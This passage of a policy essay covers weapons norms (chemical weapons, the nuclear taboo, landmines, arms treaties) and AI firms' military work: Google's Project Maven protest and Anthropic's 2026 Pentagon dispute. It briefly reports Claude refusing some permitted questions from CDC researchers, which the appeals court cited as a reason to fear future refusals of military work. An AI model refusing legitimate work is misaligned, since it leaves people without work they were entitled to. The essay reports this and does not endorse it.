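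Fear of retaliation probably mattered most in deterring well-armed enemies from using gas on each other. The stigma against chemical weapons better explains why governments didn't use gas on some weaker enemies, and why governments that do use it nearly always deny it.

### What Iraq, Syria and Russia paid

Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and later added nerve agents. In March 1988 it also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks on Iranian troops, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no penalty. The United States and other governments continued to help Iraq because they wanted to prevent an Iranian victory. Iraq lost its chemical weapons only after it had invaded Kuwait and been defeated in 1991, when the Security Council ordered it to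 disarm under inspection.

Syria faced greater consequences for using chemical weapons, mostly because other countries threatened force. In August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, at suburbs of Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's estimate. The United States prepared air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

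President Assad's government had not given up everything. It had declared 26 sites, but DW reports that the OPCW believed there were about 100 more. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. American, British and French forces struck again a year later, after an attack on Douma. In April 2021 the Convention's members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). By then Assad had recaptured most of the country's large cities.

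Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, partly as a reward for its willingness to destroy munitions that Assad had hidden, Newsday reports. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of these bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The new rulers wanted good relations with the West, so Syria's lost standing gave them a reason to cooperate. Assad had mainly wanted to stay in power, which the suspension did little to threaten.

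The findings from Ukraine mostly concern tear gas. The Convention allows police to use it but forbids it as a method of warfare. The United States had earlier used tear gas in Vietnam to force enemy soldiers out of tunnels, and argued that the 1925 ban did not cover it. OPCW (2024) found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian trench. OPCW (2025) and a third report that summer found CS again. The Sun Malaysia (2025) noted that the third report blamed neither side.

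In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, with technical help from the OPCW, concluded that Russian forces had dropped a CS tear gas grenade on Ukrainian troops from a drone in September 2024 (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Ukraine says there have been about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024) reports that Britain and the United States had already accused Russia of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent.

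Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine of using banned chemicals. Its envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its standards but had not itself said who was responsible.

Russia's losses have been mostly diplomatic. In 2023 it missed re-election to the OPCW's executive council by a single vote, and it has failed to regain a seat every year since. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) reports that it received 46 votes in November 2026, while Poland won a seat with 117. The United States and Britain have also imposed sanctions on Russian officials and organisations linked to the attacks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand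 Russia stop using chemical agents*. These measures add little to the penalties Russia already faced for the invasion. They are unlikely to stop an army that has accepted enormous casualties to capture trenches from using chemical agents to force defenders out of them.

### The nuclear taboo

The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, and the nuclear powers have never agreed to a general ban on using the bomb. None of them has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. Even so, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

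In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes part of this record to a norm. She looked for cases in which fear of nuclear retaliation should have been weak. The United States was the only country with the bomb until 1949, and its later enemies in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. She studied what American leaders told one another in private. In 1953, when the Eisenhower administration was considering using nuclear weapons in the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it. In Tannenwald's account, leaders at first saw the taboo as an outside constraint, since using the bomb would have angered allies and the public. Later officials increasingly shared it, and by the Gulf War of 1991 they hardly treated nuclear weapons as an option.

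Critics offer more practical explanations. The Soviet Union already had the bomb during the Korean War and might have retaliated against American allies. In 1967 a group of physicists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would do the United States little good in Vietnam, because the enemy's forces were scattered and American bases would make excellent targets if the other side obtained nuclear weapons too. The political scientist T. V. Paul calls non-use a "tradition" rather than a taboo, one that leaders follow largely because they worry about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent. Leaders might abandon a tradition if the stakes changed, whereas a true taboo would make using nuclear weapons unthinkable. It was not unthinkable to Richard Nixon, who in 1972 suggested to his adviser Henry Kissinger that they use a nuclear bomb in Vietnam, which Kissinger said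 would be too much.

The private records are good evidence that leaders expected to suffer consequences for breaking the norm, but they can't show what those leaders would have done if using nuclear weapons had been a clear way to win. Researchers have tried to put ordinary people in that position through survey experiments.

### Asking the public to choose

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. In the story, the United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version.

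When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, about 19% of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed, about half did. Nearly half said they would approve if the president chose the nuclear strike even though it had no military advantage. People who opposed it mostly worried that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. The researchers concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons is weak and easily overcome when the weapons are useful.

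*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) made the moral objection to a nuclear strike much stronger, in a scenario modeled on the choice Truman faced in 1945. Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invaded, but the war stalled. The president could either march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender.

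About 56% preferred the bomb to an invasion when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still did when it would kill 2 million. In both versions, roughly 59% said they would approve of the president using it. A conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians had more support, at about 67%, so people did have some aversion to nuclear weapons in particular. When the alternative was a compromise peace instead of an invasion, support for the bomb fell to about 40%.

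Later studies partly confirmed these results. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, found that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also put military advantage first. But Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reran part of the Iran study with added questions about law and ethics. Most of their participants thought it wrong to target civilians, and thinking about the rules first made people less willing to support an attack. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that detailed information about what a nuclear explosion does to people also reduced support. So people's answers depend partly on what a survey brings to mind, and in a real decision, lawyers, generals and advisers would raise these issues.

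Leaders may also be more cautious than the public. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of Cold War games in which officials and military officers played out imaginary crises. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly because they feared escalation and damage to America's reputation. The surveys are therefore a limited test of Tannenwald's argument, which is mostly about people in government. But they do undermine one part of it. If a president expected a nuclear strike to save many American lives, public disgust might not be strong enough to stop him.

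### The campaign against landmines

States had much less to gain from landmines than from nuclear weapons. An anti-personnel mine costs a few dollars and explodes when somebody steps on it, sometimes decades after the war. In 1992 six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Surgeons and mine-clearance workers in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan supplied much of its evidence. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study that questioned whether mines were of much use even to armies. Price, who also studied this campaign, observes that it tied its demand for a ban to older norms. Campaigners argued that mines harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, and that governments should treat them as they treated poison gas.

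The usual disarmament talks worked by consensus, so any large military power could block a ban on anti-personnel mines. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited the governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately and sign it in Ottawa by the end of the following year. At the final talks in Oslo, countries could decide by vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula, and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans using, producing, storing and transferring the mines.

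The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, so the campaign tried to make mines shameful even for countries that had not signed. This worked best on the United States, which exported no anti-personnel mines for about three decades and seems to have used them only once after the Gulf War of 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. Legal trade in the mines almost ended. Members of the convention have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*.

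American restraint was easy to reverse. President Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine two years later. In 2025 the second Trump administration lifted the limits again, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Russia never stopped using mines. The stigma mostly influenced the United States, a rich country with aircraft, guided weapons and few enemies near its borders.

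### Withdrawals on Russia's border

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some of its neighbours to reconsider the weapons bans they had joined. Lithuania left the separate convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, which ReliefWeb called unprecedented. That same month, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They argued that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated", according to Ukrinform's *Poland, Baltic States pulling from anti-personnel landmines convention*. Finland followed in April. Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention requires six months' notice, so the withdrawals took effect in stages.

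| Country | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The five governments wanted to leave while they were still at peace, because a member that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war, so withdrawing would not have freed it in time. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the Convention, arguing that nobody could have foreseen a war like this one when it joined. *Legality and Reality* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, finds this argument hard to sustain, because the treaty's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war.

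ICDS is more sympathetic to the military case. In 2023 dense Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive by slowing the attackers and holding them under fire. The Baltic states hope to delay a Russian invasion in the same way, and plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts. However, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* that leaving the Convention is very unlikely to bring a significant military advantage and will endanger the countries' own civilians. The evidence from 2023 doesn't settle their disagreement, because the Russian defences combined anti-personnel mines with trenches, artillery and anti-vehicle mines, and the Convention bans only the anti-personnel mines.

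The withdrawals drew strong criticism but few penalties. The UN's human rights chief said he was "gravely alarmed". Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that 21 eminent people, including Axworthy, urged the governments to reconsider. Canada, which had led the original campaign among governments and has troops in Latvia, expressed regret but blamed Russia. If an act is truly stigmatized, others should judge it the same way whatever the reason for it, but the departing countries' allies accepted the reason for the withdrawals.

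The countries that left the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention are now rearming. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Polish officials have talked of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. In 2015 it finished destroying a stockpile of more than a million, according to the Convention.

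The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, and Lebanon had recently joined during a conflict. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The withdrawals did little to cause that increase. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) ranks Myanmar first and Syria second for casualties, and neither country has ever joined the treaty.

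For Russia's neighbours, the main change in the compliance condition described earlier was a rise in *G*, the gain from defection. Disapproval hurt them about as much in 2025 as it would have in 2015, but by then they thought mines might help them survive an invasion. The norm still influenced how they left the landmine treaty. Unlike Syria, which hid its sarin, they gave notice, explained their reasons and promised to respect the laws of war.

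### Has a major power ever given up a weapon it could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They accept that smaller countries have given up powerful weapons, but usually because a stronger ally offered protection.

They apply the same test to treaties that seem to contradict their argument. The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons, but nuclear weapons could do the same job better. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but by then the superpowers had largely given up on putting weapons in space, and other countries could easily see what they launched. The treaty also limited only deployment, which a rival can answer fairly quickly, whereas catching up with secret research may take years.

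The United States and Russia allowed foreign inspectors to watch them destroy about 68,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and both opened their chemical industries to routine visits. A critic could cite this important precedent for inspection against Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those that smaller countries accept under the nuclear treaty. It doesn't refute the claim about substitutes, though, because both countries had explosives and nuclear weapons that could serve the same military purposes.

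A stronger counterexample is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues answer that the treaty limited deployment, that the defences of the time would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. Their first point is incomplete, because the treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Missile defence also has no obvious substitute, since the threat of retaliation may discourage an attack but can't stop a missile that has been launched.

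The treaty also survived President Reagan's research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles, announced in 1983. His officials later reinterpreted the treaty to allow tests in space, but Congress refused to pay for tests that the traditional reading prohibited. The United States didn't leave until 2002, when it wanted protection against small arsenals such as the one it feared North Korea would build.

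But their second point is a good one. In 1972 each side could overwhelm a defence by building more missiles, usually for less than the defence cost, so both saved money by agreeing to limit defences. The ABM Treaty shows that rivals can limit the development of a weapon for thirty years when they doubt that it would work. It is weaker evidence that they would limit a weapon both expect to be decisive.

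The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to such a case. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their number, size and guns. The countries scrapped dozens of ships, some unfinished. But navies could put the money they saved into cruisers, submarines and aircraft. Japan also came to want a larger share than the treaty gave it. It announced its withdrawal in 1934, and the limits expired two years later.

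Two later agreements are weak counterexamples for similar reasons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other inspect their bases. Both kept missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Major powers joined that ban too, but their armies could still shoot enemy soldiers.

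A weakness of the claim is that "substitute" is vague. Almost any weapon has some alternative, so a defender of the claim could explain away every treaty after the fact. It would be fairer to count an alternative as a substitute only if it did the same job about as well at a similar cost. Missile defence had no substitute by that standard, but it does not meet the requirement that the technology be powerful. Battleships were powerful, but they had partial substitutes and the limits on them lasted only 14 years.

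The nuclear taboo concerns only use, and the countries that observed it continued to build better bombs, so it is not an example of the kind of restraint that Emery-Xu and colleagues cannot find. Oppenheimer's committee had asked for that restraint, but Truman rejected its advice on the hydrogen bomb even though he had atomic bombs as a substitute.

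## AI workers, AI companies and military contracts

President Truman could overrule Oppenheimer's committee because other physicists were willing to build the hydrogen bomb. Much of today's military AI comes from private companies, so their employees and executives can also refuse to supply it. Google's staff tried this in 2018 and persuaded the company to leave a Pentagon programme. Anthropic tried it in 2026, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

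### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to bring AI into military use quickly, starting with drone video. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and the department wanted software to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. Google worked on the project as a subcontractor and said that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Critics replied that the military used drone video to choose targets, so better software would help it kill people.

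Gizmodo, a technology website, reported Google's role in March 2018. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by early April. About 4,000, roughly one in twenty, eventually signed it, and about a dozen resigned.

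On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

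### Why the protest worked

Google's AI staff were hard to replace. In 2017 Element AI, a Canadian company, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. Anyone who left Google over Maven could expect offers from its rivals, which made the threat to resign credible. Bloomberg described a similar case that year, in which nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's data on separate machines and that Google needed to win sensitive government work. Their colleagues supported them, and managers postponed the feature.

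The contract was also small. Google told staff it was worth $9 million, while emails leaked to The Intercept put it at $15 million, with hopes of $250 million a year later on. The largest of these figures was about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In terms of the compliance condition described earlier, Google had little to gain from breaking the staff's norm and could have lost a lot of talent. Some officials and politicians criticised Google afterwards, but the government did not punish it.

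The protest is a counterexample to Emery-Xu and colleagues' prediction that scientists and engineers will side with their own country when tensions rise. Thousands of Google employees, many of them American, opposed work for the American military. But the United States was not at war with a major power in 2018, and few people then thought the work would decide which country dominated the next century.

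Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military, took over much of the work, and Microsoft and Amazon won parts of it. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest changed what Google did, but there is little sign that it slowed the programme for long.

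Protests elsewhere were less successful. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept the contract and said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom.

### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it had promised not to build. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change in a blog post. Citing a global competition for leadership in AI, they argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use.

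In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". International law allows most weapons, so the company can now accept work that its earlier pledge ruled out. Its reasons for the change were mostly about competition, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect to defeat norms, and had little to do with whether the pledge had been a mistake in 2018.

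The Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google had not consulted its employees, and some staff mocked the decision on an internal message board. Google did not restore the pledge. A year earlier, about 200 people at DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it had not done so.

Google's military work has grown since then. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. By June 2026 it was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Anthropic's Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

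### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

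In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other companies would face the same demand.

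In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each refusal. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, might one day be vital for defence. But he thought current AI was too unreliable for them, and he offered to help the department improve it. He objected to mass surveillance on democratic grounds, and thought the law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

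His argument about weapons rests on professional knowledge, because Anthropic tests its models and knows how they fail. His argument about surveillance depends more on a political judgement that a software company has no special authority to make.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Only contract terms restricted the military version. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, so it would probably have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. Either side's terms may therefore have had little immediate effect on military operations. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could set such limits at all.

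### Threats and penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Hegseth also said the department could instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the department would be treating the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential.

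Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated matters.

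The formal designation in March was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. But more than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. These figures come from Anthropic, which gave them while asking a court for help.

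The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That month, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. In April the White House and Anthropic discussed working together on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

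### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

The law Lin applied defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The department had also praised Anthropic and given it a high security clearance while the same restrictions were in force. Lin did not order the department to buy from Anthropic, and she wrote that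 it was free to choose another supplier but not to punish a critic.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

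On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but said that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trained Claude to decline some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the military considered necessary. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

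The appeals judges relied partly on past incidents in which Claude had refused some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had since worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government had dropped its claim that the company could change the military version after installation, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and might supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

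Under these rulings, the government may keep Claude out of defence work but may not impose the much wider boycott that Trump and Hegseth announced. The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). So the dispute apparently went into December 2026 with the request undecided and the exclusion from defence work still in force.

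### Who should set the limits

Trump and Hegseth both made versions of the argument that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Their insults aside, the argument has merit. If every supplier could set its own ethical conditions, the military would have to plan operations around the opinions of several companies, and those opinions might change with their management.

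The limits also raise a practical worry, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company's executives to decide. Michael said in court papers that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would need to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The department's dependence on Claude made the problem worse. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was the first company of its kind to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military needed months to replace them.

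Anthropic's defenders can answer that the department can buy from another company, as Hegseth told Amodei, so a refusal to sell is not a veto. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any role in military decisions beyond its usage terms, and the telephone call was part of an offer to make exceptions to those terms. An engineer who thinks a product will fail dangerously should also be able to say so and decline to supply it. "Lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has not yet written rules for a new technology, and the executive branch often decides for itself, in secret, what the law allows.

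The argument from democracy is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose suppliers that accept its terms, and to insist on those terms before it comes to depend on a supplier. It is a much weaker reason for telling defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, since that would punish the company for a lawful refusal without making any weapon more reliable. Congress could also decide the limits of surveillance itself, rather than leave them to a company, by restricting what data the government may buy and analyse. Those restrictions would apply whichever supplier the government used.

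Michael has also described the refusal more broadly than the court record does, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The California court's account lists only two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Weapons makers may still have found the terms hard to interpret, because a drone maker can't always be sure whether later versions will choose their own targets.

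### Can a company keep a norm that the state punishes?

Anthropic kept its norm and had not accepted the Pentagon's terms by late November, nine months after the deadline. The dispute did not stop investors from backing it. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed 17% above the offer price but lost much of that gain by the next morning.

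In the compliance condition, a state that punishes a company for keeping a norm increases *G*, because the company can avoid the penalty by abandoning the norm. Anthropic was unusually well protected because most of its customers had nothing to do with the military and Lin's order blocked the broadest measures within a month. When the government argued that Anthropic's rising value showed it had not suffered, Lin replied that the order was the reason. Without independent courts, the same refusal might have harmed the company far more.

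A small company that depends on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any warning. That fear may already have led some suppliers to accept terms they disliked, but nobody can count those that did so quietly.

Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, also did not join the refusal, and announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since a competitor had just replaced his company. As with Project Maven, the military could replace a supplier that refused. If the refused uses are dangerous, Anthropic's restraint protects the public only to the extent that other companies share it or that switching suppliers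 takes time.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing how AI could go wrong. Retired military officers, former judges, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. Their support may have helped in court, but it did not persuade OpenAI or Google to withdraw. Like the scientists who petitioned Truman in 1945, the employees could give the government their views but could not deny it the technology.

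### What employees lost after 2018

In 2018, Google's staff forced the company to change course. Eight years later, the best-known refusal came from a chief executive, and employees at other companies were supporting a competitor. Nobody has measured AI workers' bargaining power directly, but several changes suggest that most of them have less than in 2018.

Employees have more reason to fear for their jobs than they did in 2018. Google dismissed about 12,000 people in 2023, its largest round of cuts until then. In April 2024 some of its employees occupied offices to protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, and said they had disrupted work. A sit-in is more disruptive than a letter, so the comparison with 2018 isn't exact. But the dismissals showed that the company was now willing to lose employees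 over a government contract.

The rewards for military work have also grown. The July 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million each, compared with the roughly $15 million Google first expected from Maven. The penalties the government tried to impose on Anthropic were larger still, so an employee who asks a company to refuse military work is now asking it to risk much more than one contract.

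The work has also changed. For Maven, Google's engineers helped adapt software to drone footage, and people who objected could decline that task. A modern AI model is general, so the same system can write code for a bank and summarise intelligence for an army. Someone who helps train it can't easily withhold their contribution from the military without leaving the main project. Once the military has installed a model, it can also keep using that version without the staff who built it. Anthropic made special versions of Claude for national security customers, so some distinctly military work remained. But its staff could not have switched off a model the Pentagon already had.

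The best AI researchers are an exception to this decline. They may be even harder to replace than they were in 2018. In 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Amodei's claim that recruits care about a company's practices suggests one reason Anthropic held firm. If it had given in, it might have lost the people who had joined because of its principles. The California court recorded the company's position that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". So a few dozen researchers might still be able to stop a company from taking a contract if they threatened to leave together before it delivered the model.

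## AI companies' promises to stop at dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may do with a finished model. AI companies have also promised to restrain themselves by testing their models for dangerous abilities and holding back any they can't make safe. These public promises are *voluntary commitments*, which no law obliges a company to make or keep. The most important ones come from *frontier AI companies*, which train models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Stopping could hurt such a company badly, because its rivals might overtake it within months.

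### The Asilomar principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and executives to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Thousands of people later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

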